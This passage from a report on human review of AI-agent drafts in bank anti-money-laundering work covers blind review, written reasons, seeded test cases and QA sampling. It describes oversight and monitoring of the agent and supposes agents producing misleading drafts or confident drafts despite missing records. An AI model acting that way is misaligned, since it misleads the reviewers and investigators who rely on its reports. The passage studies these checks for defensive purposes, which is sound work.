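| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst with 10 minutes, but those who started alone did best with 30. The differences between individual groups were no longer significant at 30 minutes, but the reversal between the two time limits was significant. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it.

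The effect may differ for agent drafts, because the chatbot answered questions about the documents and did not give people a finished verdict that might be wrong. But if a bank hides the verdict and keeps a target of 60 drafts a day, reviewers may make a poor first judgment and then have no time to learn from the draft.

### The cost of a blind share

In the medical experiments, doctors had to study the case whether or not they saw the AI first, so the order made little difference to the time. At a bank, the draft replaces most of the investigation, and withholding it means doing that work again. Suppose a blind review takes 20 minutes and checking a draft takes five. If the bank reviews a share b of its alerts blind, the average time per alert is:

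20 × b + 5 × (1 − b) = 5 + 15b minutes

| Share reviewed blind | Average time per alert | Alerts in 450 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 minutes | 90 |
| 10% | 6.5 minutes | 69 |
| 25% | 8.75 minutes | 51 |
| 50% | 12.5 minutes | 36 |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 22 |

Reviewing 10% of alerts blind raises the average time per alert by 30%. The increase is smaller at a bank that already checks its drafts properly. If each check takes 12 minutes, as in the earlier example, the average rises by about 7%, to 12.8 minutes.

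Reviewing a small share of alerts blind won't catch many mistakes by itself. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly proposed closing 50 of 10,000 alerts, and a 10% sample would contain about five of them. If blind reviewers caught 85% of these, the same share of suspicious alerts that analysts caught working by hand, they would catch about four. If the five-minute checks caught 10% of the other 45, the overall catch rate would be 17.5%. To reach the required 40%, the bank would have to review 40% of its alerts blind, at an average of 11 minutes each, which is longer than a first-level review usually takes without an agent.

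A 10% share makes more sense for finding out what the agent gets wrong. QA staff could also do blind reviews after the alerts have closed.

### Current products and a possible trial

No bank or supplier appears to have published a design that withholds the agent's verdict, and several advertise the opposite. In *Can Agentic AI Investigate AML Alerts With the Same Rigor*, Hawk promises to summarize the data "before an analyst even opens an alert" and to turn long reviews of false positives into "quick, confident approvals". Unit21, another supplier, describes agents that recommend closing or escalating an alert, and a person can override the recommendation. Castellum.AI's agent classifies the alert and writes the rationale, according to *The End of the Manual Alert Review Era*. The article *managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening level 1 compliance* advises compliance officers to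 give analysts a recommendation with plain-language reasons and leave the final decision to them.

A bank could test whether hiding the verdict helps by randomly assigning alerts to two groups. Reviewers would see the agent's draft from the start in one group, and only after checking the underlying records and entering a disposition in the other. In both groups, the agent would finish its draft before the reviewer opened the case. The bank would mainly measure the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, and would separately track needless escalations and time per alert.

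The software would also have to hide the verdict in the work queue. Radiologists in Germany's breast screening program could see in their work queue which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some used the AI-supported viewer for those mammograms and other software for the rest, so the researchers had to change their analysis. Bank reviewers shouldn't be able to choose which alerts they handle with the agent's verdict showing.

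The bank should keep both the first and the final answer, so that it can tell whether the reveal helps or hurts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with two AI agents, offers two measures that a bank could adapt:

- over-reliance = the share of right first answers that reviewers change when the agent is wrong
- under-reliance = the share of wrong first answers that reviewers keep when the agent is right

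Both should be as close to zero as possible. If over-reliance is high, the bank should send disagreements to somebody else.

The trial would need a lot of alerts because wrong drafts are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 10% to 30%, the bank would need about 62 wrong drafts in each group. If one closure in 200 is wrong, each group would need about 12,000 alerts. Senior investigators would have to work out which drafts were wrong, and at 20 minutes per alert, checking both groups would take about 8,000 hours. The bank could avoid most of that work by adding past alerts that it knows the agent got wrong, provided they remained rare enough that reviewers didn't start expecting them.

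The results of Zhi and colleagues suggest running the trial twice, once at the bank's normal target and once with more time per alert. A bank that tested hiding the verdict only with the extra time could find that it worked well, then introduce it at the normal target and catch fewer wrong drafts than before.

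## Do mandatory written reasons make reviewers think?

A remedy that takes less work than blind review is to show reviewers the agent's draft but make them write why they agree or disagree with it. This would restore some of the explaining that analysts did when they worked by hand. However, people can justify a decision without looking for evidence. Whether they look seems to depend on when they write the reason and who they expect to read it.

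### When people expect to explain themselves

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify a decision to somebody. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to defend them to another participant. Some in the second group knew whether that participant was liberal or conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the participant's views. People wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position, and the researchers scored how far these thoughts recognized and connected different sides of the issue.

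People who knew their listener's views shifted their own toward them. Those who didn't know the listener's views and hadn't yet taken a position thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position mostly looked for arguments to defend it.

These issues had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that complex thinking is more accurate. But it does suggest that a bank should put the field for written reasons before the decision, because reviewers are more likely to think if they have to write before they choose. If they choose "close" first, they will probably write a defense of closing.

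*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarizes the review as finding that accountability usually helps most when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that people must also respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

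Wilkins objects that people at work usually know who their audience is. A bank reviewer knows that the bank bought the agent to get rid of false positives, and may write whatever supports closing the alert. Having somebody outside the team read the reasons might help if reviewers can't guess that person's view of a case.

*Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) simulated a meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led advertising staff to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. It also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were right.

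### Accountability with automated aids

Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability in people who supervise automation. In one (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), gave 52 students an aid for a simulated combat identification task. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability removed the difference. At both levels, the aid was wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile, which may not be true for a bank reviewer who sees one wrong closure in 200.

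The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making pilots accountable in a flight simulation did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. Bank reviewers who already worry about losing their jobs may also gain little from having to explain their decisions.

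Reminding people that they are responsible seems to achieve even less. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. There were 93 participants, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Those who had read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read that the decision was their responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose better-suited applicants. A bank would probably do better to show reviewers examples of the agent's mistakes than to print "You are responsible for this decision" above the signature.

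Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being prepared to explain oneself. A sign-off makes a reviewer responsible, but a written reason doesn't make them accountable if nobody reads it. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a simulation with an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview afterward. This expectation affected how many resources they shared and what both players scored, even with no authority figure in the room. The experiment did not test whether people caught the automation's mistakes. No one knows how long such effects last, because most of the experiments were short, while a bank reviewer might have to write 60 reasons a day for years.

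### When only disagreement needs a reason

A bank might let reviewers approve a draft with one click but require a paragraph from anyone who rejects it, since the draft already contains reasons for its own conclusion. This makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and even a small amount of extra work affects what people choose.

Beck and colleagues showed this in their experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Some workers could reject a figure with a click, while others also had to type in the right one. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

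Workers who had to type the right figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent. So the typing requirement did not reduce accuracy, but at a bank it would make reviewers miss more wrong closures, which do more damage than the needless objections it would sometimes prevent.

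Typing a number is also much less work than writing a paragraph. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's recommendation required extra documentation, but their experiment can't answer that question.

The workers lacked knowledge as well as effort, and making reviewers write a reason can't supply knowledge they don't have. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A small bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

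Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the wrong ones. At a bank, the reviewer could reject the café draft by naming one problem, and somebody else would rewrite it. The bank could also require the same kind of short answer whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. Disagreeing would then take no more work than agreeing, but every case would take extra time.

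Suppose the reviewer with 60 drafts and 450 minutes spends two minutes writing each reason. This takes two hours and leaves time for about 25 full checks instead of 35. If the reviewer checks no more carefully, the catch rate falls from 47% to about 33%, which is below the 40% needed to match analysts working by hand. Even if all 25 checks were perfect, the rate would be only slightly above 40%. The field is therefore worthwhile only if the bank lowers the target or if writing reasons makes reviewers notice mistakes in drafts they would otherwise have approved.

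### Four fields for the café alert

The wording of the field also matters. Here is what a careless reviewer and a careful one might enter in four kinds of field for the misleading café draft, which proposes closing the alert:

| Field | Boilerplate answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text: "Explain your decision" | "Activity is consistent with the customer's business. No suspicion." | "A festival could explain the deposits, but not why all the cash went to another company the same day." |
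| Tick boxes | "Transactions reviewed" and "Counterparties reviewed", both ticked | "Recipient's business confirmed from an outside record": No |
| "Name the strongest evidence against this conclusion" | "None identified." | "The café never paid this supplier before the festival." |
| Link to a record the reviewer opened | The transaction list, which the draft already cites | The company register, with a note that the recipient deals in property |

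Free text lets a careful reviewer describe an unusual problem, but it doesn't make a careless one look further, since they can give a boilerplate answer that would fit almost any café in the country.

A bank may like tick boxes merely because they are quick to fill in and easy to count. A reviewer who ticks "Counterparties reviewed" is vouching for their own diligence, and few will admit to skipping a step. Boxes are more useful for factual questions to which the answer might be no. A reviewer can still tick such a box falsely, but somebody else can check the answer.

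Asking for the strongest evidence against the conclusion is the most direct way to make a reviewer consider another explanation. It targets the hardest kind of error, a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts. But most alerts are innocent, so "none identified" will often be an honest answer. If the software rejects that answer, reviewers will learn to enter something trivial, such as that a café deposited cash. Asking for one fact is better than asking for a list, because people who expect to justify a decision sometimes give irrelevant details too much weight.

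Software can check the required link against the access log to confirm that the reviewer opened the record. But a reviewer can open a record in a second without reading it, and if any record will do, most reviewers will choose the first one the draft cites. For cases with unfamiliar counterparties, the bank could require a record the draft does not cite, which would lead the café reviewer to check the company register or the owner's second account. This would waste time on a sanctions alert where the birth dates are 40 years apart.

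The most promising choice is probably to combine the last two options, so that reviewers give one fact against the draft's conclusion and link to the record where they looked for it. This is a judgment, which a bank could test by randomly assigning reviewers to different versions of the written-reason field and comparing the share of errors they catch.

### Copied and machine-written reasons

Reviewers who have to write 60 reasons a day will look for ways to avoid writing them. The easiest is to paste a sentence from the agent's draft. Products that fill in the analyst's documentation remove even that step. If the agent also fills in the reviewer's reason, that reason only repeats the agent's opinion, and the bank has no record of what the reviewer thought.

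Using a different AI model doesn't solve this. If the reviewer gives it only the draft and asks for a reason to close the alert, it will probably reword the festival story. A bank can block pasting, but reviewers can retype a sentence. A ban on all AI help would also cover harmless uses, such as correcting the grammar in a reviewer's own notes.

Software can look for copying by measuring how similar two texts are. A simple method divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "The cash came from a street festival". Three possible reasons would score as follows:

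| Reason | How the reviewer produced it | Similarity to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| "The cash came from a street festival" | Pasted it | 1.00 |
| "The cash did not come from a street festival" | Checked and disagreed | 0.60 |
| "Festival sales account for these deposits" | Had another model reword the draft | 0.08 |

By this measure, the reviewer who disagreed with the draft seems more likely to have copied it than the one who had a model reword it. More advanced methods compare meaning instead of words and would probably rate the reworded sentence as close to the draft. But they would give a similar score to the sentence of an honest reviewer who had checked the festival and reached the same conclusion.

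Comparing a reviewer's reasons across cases has the same weakness. Identical text on 200 sanctions alerts could mean that the reviewer stopped reading, or that the date of birth really did rule out a match in all 200. Similarity scores can find pasted text and help a bank choose which reasons to sample for QA, but they can't show whether the reviewer thought about the case. A correct, relevant fact that the draft left out is better evidence that the reviewer did, although a model with access to the records could also add one.

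### The agent's own explanation

A reviewer may also copy the agent's explanation because it seems convincing. Experiments give little support for the claim, often made by suppliers, that explanations are a safeguard. In Jabbour's study, visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased recommendations, and Feedzai's fraud analysts performed about as well with meaningless explanations as with real ones. Beck and colleagues cite another experiment in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. So a reviewer who rightly closes an alert could still learn something false from the explanation and apply it to the next case.

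Explanations can help only if using them is easier than doing the task without them and people have a reason to check, according to the Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*. The lack of a reason to check may be why some experiments found so little benefit, since Ziadeh and Knoche found that many participants had no stake in the task.

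An explanation for a sanctions alert can meet the first condition by showing two birth dates side by side. The café draft doesn't meet it, because it calls the recipient a supplier and the reviewer can't check that without starting a new search. The agent could put the company's register entry next to the claim, or state that it found no record supporting it. The reviewer could then check the claim in seconds, and would have something to write in the field other than the agent's explanation.

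## What can seeded test cases measure and improve?

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the bank puts in the normal queue. It can show whether a reviewer would notice a bad draft, which a written reason doesn't. If the bank plants a mistake in the draft and the reviewer approves it, the bank knows that the check failed. The idea is now best developed in airport security, but Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

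### False bombs in real luggage

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, staff inspect the bag further. The software also alerts screeners to planted threats they missed, and it logs every result.

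The best evidence on whether these scores predict detection of real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analyzed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

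However, screeners found a smaller share of real items (79%) than of planted ones. A bank should likewise expect its reviewers to catch a larger share of seeded mistakes than of real ones.

The scores were less useful for judging individuals. Psychologists measure a test's reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They usually want at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. In the first six months of the study, reaching 0.7 took 93 planted threats per screener and reaching 0.8 took 159. In the last six months, those numbers rose to 189 and 324, because most screeners now scored so well that their scores differed little.

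Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had reported the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Cabin baggage screeners scored so high that their results in one period only weakly predicted their results in the next. Harder images gave much more reliable scores for checked-luggage screeners. The checked-luggage system showed complete prerecorded bags, half of them harmless, so it could also count false alarms, and screeners could not get a perfect score by flagging every bag.

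### Building a seeded alert

Two published proposals apply this method to AI agents, but neither includes a trial. Leigh Coney, the consultant who recommended weekly AI skeptics, told American Banker that companies could periodically insert errors into AI outputs and track whether reviewers find them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes the same for human oversight of agents in general. Some banks may already do this without publishing the results.

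A bank could plant a mistake in the draft of a live alert, much as TIP adds a bomb to a real bag. This would look realistic, but a real customer would suffer if the software failed to restore the correct draft. Reusing an entire old case is safer, and it lets several reviewers face the same test. For the café, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a solved case, such as a café that a senior investigator reported two years ago.
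2. Change the names and move the dates forward, both in the draft and in every record the reviewer might open.
3. Write a plausible draft with one known mistake, such as the festival story with a proposal to close the alert.
4. Put the case in the normal queue, and record the reviewer's decision, the time taken and the records opened.
5. Withdraw the case as soon as the reviewer signs, before it can lead to a SAR or any action on a customer, and tell the reviewer the answer.

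The most useful mistakes to plant are ones the agent has made in real cases. A bank can save wrong drafts that its reviewers corrected, but these mistakes will be easier to catch than average because somebody has already caught them. The bank also needs some that got past the first reviewer.

A seeded test case doesn't have to look perfect. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a later experiment with 83 screeners, found that threats at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage were easier to spot. It estimated that removing this flaw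 would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

A fake alert may be harder to disguise than a fake bomb, because a good reviewer looks outside the file. A search for the renamed café would find no website, and the company register would have no entry for its supplier. The most careful reviewers would therefore be the most likely to recognize the test. A bank could supply saved copies of the outside pages, or seed only cases that reviewers can solve from internal records. Sanctions alerts would be the easiest to build, since the answer often depends on a name and a date of birth.

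The bank also has to keep seeded cases out of its alert statistics, the data it uses to adjust its monitoring software, and anything the agent learns from. This requires a list of the seeded cases, stored where neither the reviewers nor the agent can read it. When a reviewer correctly escalates a seeded case, the bank has to intercept it before it reaches a senior investigator, who might otherwise spend a day investigating a fictitious café.

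Someone outside the review team should hold the answers to the test cases. In the UK, the contractor QinetiQ creates and manages the test images for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page on its own website. A bank could use its internal auditors. The manager of the review team would be a poor choice, because easy tests would make the team look good. The agent's supplier would be too, because it has an interest in showing that people catch the agent's mistakes.

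### Testing the reviewer or the agent

A seeded case tests for automation bias only if the draft is wrong. If the bank plants a case about a suspicious café and the draft correctly proposes escalating it, a reviewer can pass the test by agreeing with the draft without reading the case.

| What the bank plants | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Suspicious café, draft proposes closing | Whether the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation |
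| Suspicious café, draft omits the second account | Whether the reviewer notices what is missing |
| Suspicious café, draft correctly proposes escalating | Nothing about automation bias |
| Innocent café, draft correctly proposes closing | Whether the reviewer rejects good drafts |
| Raw alert from a solved case, with no draft | The agent first, and the reviewer only if the agent gets it wrong |

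Planting raw alerts shows how well the agent and the reviewer do together, but it tests the reviewer inefficiently. If the agent misses 25% of suspicious alerts, as in the earlier example, planting 100 suspicious alerts produces only 25 wrong closures for the reviewer to catch. A bank can test the agent separately, without using the reviewers' time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarizing a deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem. A bank could remove the café's transaction list and check whether the agent reports the gap or writes a confident draft anyway.

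### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a reviewer gets 20 seeded drafts with mistakes and misses four. The miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. The reviewer could be very good and unlucky, or fairly poor and lucky. More cases narrow the range:

| Wrong drafts seeded | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
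| 600 | 120 | 20% | 17% to 23% |

A perfect score also leaves the reviewer's true miss rate uncertain. A reviewer with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)⁶⁰ chance of catching all of 60 cases. This is about 5% when m is 5%, so a reviewer who misses none of 60 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 5%. For a reviewer who misses none of 20, the limit is about 14%.

Ranking reviewers on 20 cases each would therefore be unfair. If 30 equally good reviewers all miss 20% of wrong drafts in the long run, about two of them will miss no more than one of their 20 by luck alone, and about one will miss eight or more. A manager would probably praise the first two and send the other for retraining.

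A short test can still identify someone who isn't checking at all. Someone who catches 40% of seeded cases on average, the rate needed in the earlier example, has a 0.6% chance of missing ten in a row, so ten straight misses are good evidence of a problem.

A few cases per person also add up to a useful result for a team. If 30 reviewers see 20 cases each, the bank has 600 results, as in the last row of the table. But the interval in that row assumes the results are independent. If all 30 reviewers see the same 20 cases, the bank learns a lot about those cases and much less about other mistakes the agent might make. The bank also needs enough cases to measure each kind of mistake separately.

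If the bank seeds two wrong drafts a day among a reviewer's 60, it collects 20 results in two working weeks and 100 in ten. Checking the seeded drafts properly, at 12 minutes each, takes about 5% of the reviewer's time. Any correct drafts the bank adds to measure false alarms would take more.

### Do planted cases make people better at the job?

Seeded cases might also improve detection, by making mistakes less rare. The best-known evidence is a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which Chen and Howe (2016) describe in detail in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Bursts of frequent targets were the only remedy that helped in their laboratory tests. People searched 1,000 baggage X-rays, of which 2% contained a target, and got no feedback. Between these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags in which half had a target and people got feedback. People then missed no more targets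 in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without them stayed about the same. In two later studies, of airport screeners and of specialists who check cells for cervical cancer, bursts improved that ability as well.

According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases, so a bank would have to keep repeating the burst. Wolfe's experiment used 40 burst cases for every 100 ordinary ones. At that rate, a reviewer with 60 drafts a day would need 24 extra cases a day, which would take nearly five hours to check properly.

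Scattering the planted cases through the queue seems to work as well as showing them in a single burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted Ts with feedback to 250 ordinary displays helped them find more of the ordinary Ts. It helped about as much as a single burst did, and false alarms stayed rare.

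But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested this was because planted targets drew their attention to similar shapes. A bank that plants only misplaced digits may therefore make reviewers better at finding misplaced digits but not at doubting a festival story. Letters on a screen are very different from case files, though, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of a broad category, such as weapons, would help people find other members of it.

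Feedback helps, but it matters which cases a bank gives it on. In another of Becker's experiments, planted targets improved detection of the frequently planted letter even without feedback, but improved detection of the rarer letter only with feedback. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 29 publications and found that, as in the experiments described earlier, people were more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every case. This favors telling reviewers how they did on the seeded cases, without also confirming each correct approval of the other cases.

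Making reviewers more suspicious also leads them to escalate more alerts needlessly. In the earlier example, about 0.5% of drafts that proposed closing an alert were wrong, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 caught 31% of them at the best threshold. If the reviewer sets the threshold as though two seeded drafts in every 60 were real mistakes, the catch rate rises to about 70%. For every 10,000 alerts, the reviewer corrects about 20 more wrong closures but makes about 640 more needless escalations. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, the extra escalations do more harm than the extra corrections prevent.

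The trade could be worthwhile if a quota had already made the reviewer too reluctant to escalate. A bank can find out by seeding both correct and wrong drafts and tracking how often reviewers reject the correct ones and accept the wrong ones. The measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues, because the seeded cases change how often reviewers expect to find a mistake.

Airports plant threats in only 1% to 4% of bags, a much smaller share than in these experiments. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But much of the data on TIP's performance is secret, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the benefit.

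### Recognition, gaming and resentment

Reviewers will learn to recognize seeded cases if the bank reuses them too often. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection of planted threats rose over four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too many times. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%. Bank reviewers may also tell colleagues about a memorable case, such as the festival story, so the bank should retire such cases after a few uses.

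Reviewers can also improve their scores without getting better at the job. They might reject anything that resembles the last test, which is another reason to seed correct drafts. They might relax after finding what they take to be the day's test, so the bank should vary the number and timing of tests. Airport screeners can make a related mistake, assuming that a bag is safe once the software indicates it contains no planted threat.

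The bank should tell staff that it seeds cases, without saying which ones. Seeding can still work when people know about it. Chen and Howe told people that they were adding targets, and the additions increased the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets than when two people read each image, but they also raised more false alarms and showed no clear gain in ability.

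Resentment probably depends more on what the bank does with the results. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, and some airports reward or penalize people for their scores. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. They suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining. Coney would share the results anonymously with the whole team. Both approaches suit small samples better than a ranking would.

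A reviewer may also miss seeded cases because they are working fast enough to meet the bank's target. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a target of 60 drafts had time to check only 35 and caught 47% of wrong closures. If a whole team misses about half of its seeded cases at that pace, retraining won't give each reviewer time to check the other 25 drafts.

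## Can re-checking a sample of closed alerts reveal rubber-stamping?

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle mistakes the bank has planted. To learn about the agent's real mistakes, a bank has to reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts. Banks did this kind of quality assurance (QA) long before they had AI agents. But wrong closures are rare enough that a sample of a few hundred may contain none. A QA reviewer who starts from the agent's draft may also accept the same false explanation as the first reviewer.

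### How QA works

In a job advertisement, SMBC, a large Japanese bank, describes a typical arrangement. Its QA testing team belongs to the financial crime compliance unit and tests that unit's own customer checks, sanctions work and investigations. Internal auditors and government examiners may later take their own samples.

Hong Kong's bank regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), revised its *Guidance Paper on Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* in 2023. The listed changes include new guidance for banks on independent assurance programs that cover the timeliness, quality and consistency of alert clearance.

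FFIEC's manual for US examiners has them base the sample on the bank's risks, known weaknesses in its monitoring, earlier findings and the quality of its audits, with no fixed sample size. Examiners then ask whether each decision to file or not file a SAR was reasonable, adequately documented and made in time. A bank's QA team can turn the same questions into a scoring sheet for closed alerts.

If a file fails, the team should find out why. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, tells them to look for a root cause, because mistakes that seem minor and unrelated may come from the same weakness. Examiners may expand the sample. If customers may have suffered harm or the bank faces significant risk, they should also consider whether the bank needs a look-back. In one example, examiners find exceptions to a bank's lending policies that the appropriate officer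 had not approved. Internal audit and loan review had both missed the problem, so the examiners also work out why those checks failed.

Part of this is easier when an agent closes the alerts. If QA finds that the agent called the café's recipient a supplier without checking the company register, the bank can search the agent's logs for every other closure where it did the same. It would be much harder to find every case where a human analyst made that assumption.

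QA can also fall behind. Accenture, a consulting firm, describes a US bank where first-level reviews met the required standards but 30,000 cases were waiting for a second review.

### A complete file with the wrong decision

A scoring sheet can measure process quality, meaning whether the reviewer followed the procedure and left a complete file, or outcome quality, meaning whether the decision was right. Here is how a simple sheet might score the misleading café draft after a reviewer has approved it:

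| Question | Café file | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file contain the transactions? | All ten deposits and the transfers out | Pass |
| Does the narrative explain them? | Festival takings and payments to a supplier | Pass |
| Do the citations lead to real records? | Yes | Pass |
| Did a reviewer sign before the deadline? | Yes | Pass |
| Was it right to close the alert? | No | Fail |

The file scores 80%. It would score 95% on a sheet with 20 questions, only one of them about the decision, and 100% on a sheet with questions only about the process.

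Process scores were more informative when analysts wrote the files themselves, because a thin file was a sign of a hurried investigation. Developers can adjust an AI agent until every file it writes passes every process question on the bank's QA sheet, so the bank's QA scores could rise even as its reviewers stop reading the files.

Process checks still have some use. Many drafts in L1 AML Bench had inadequate records, and a senior investigator who picks up a case later needs a good file. But software can check every file for missing records and late signatures. QA staff could then spend their time on the last question in the table, which takes a new investigation to answer.

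### Two hundred closures out of 10,000

In the earlier example, careless reviewers left 45 wrong closures among roughly 10,000, and careful reviewers left 10. Suppose QA draws n closures at random from a total of N, of which k are wrong, and recognizes every wrong one it sees. The chance that the sample contains no wrong closures is approximately:

(1 − n/N)^k

For a sample of 200 from 10,000, this is 0.98 to the power of 45, or about 40%, for the careless team and 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82%, for the careful team. The table gives the results for other sample sizes, with the working time if each investigation takes 20 minutes.

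| Closures sampled | Chance of a clean sample, careless team | Chance of a clean sample, careful team | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 95% | 17 hours |
| 200 | 40% | 82% | 67 hours |
| 640 | 5% | 52% | 213 hours |
| 2,600 | Almost zero | 5% | 867 hours |

A clean sample of 200 closed alerts does little to show whether a team is careful or careless. A manager who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the estimate that the team is careful only from 50% to 67%.

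QA needs to re-check about 640 closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the careless team's 45 mistakes. Finding one would be only weak evidence of carelessness, because a sample that size would also include at least one of the careful team's mistakes 48% of the time. If QA found three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 140 wrong closures in the full 10,000, a range that includes both teams' actual totals.

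The OCC interprets clean samples similarly. Examiners choose a confidence level and the highest error rate they will tolerate, which together determine the sample size. If they find no errors, they can conclude only that the true rate is below that limit. For a clean sample of 200 at 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.5%, or nearly 150 wrong closures in 10,000. Only 200 of the alerts in the example were suspicious, so from the sample alone the bank couldn't rule out having missed almost three-quarters of them.

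Combining samples over time works better. If the bank closes 10,000 alerts a month and re-checks 200 of them, in a year it should find about 11 wrong closures by the careless team and two or three by the careful one. If it treated six or more as a sign of a careless team, it would misjudge either team only about 4% of the time. But it would have to wait a year for the answer, and a new version of the agent partway through would spoil the comparison.

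### Random and targeted samples

QA can find more mistakes by looking where they are most likely. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 closures involve ten or more counterparties, and that these contain 30 of the careless team's 45 mistakes. The bank can divide a sample of 200 in several ways:

| Sample | Wrong closures QA should find | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random from all closures | 0.9 | 60% |
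| 200 at random from the complicated ones | 6 | 99.9% |
| 150 from the complicated ones, 50 from the rest | 4.6 | 99% |

Sampling only complicated cases is best for finding mistakes, but it gives a misleading overall error rate. Six mistakes in a sample of 200 is 3%, which would mean 300 wrong closures among 10,000 closed alerts when there are really 45.

In one of the OCC's hypothetical examples, examiners use their judgment to pick 24 loans out of 100, including all four of the riskiest. Five of the 24, or 21%, have the wrong accounting status, but the OCC doesn't let the examiners apply that percentage to the whole portfolio. If they had picked randomly within each risk group and weighted the results by group size, they would have estimated about nine wrong loans in 100.

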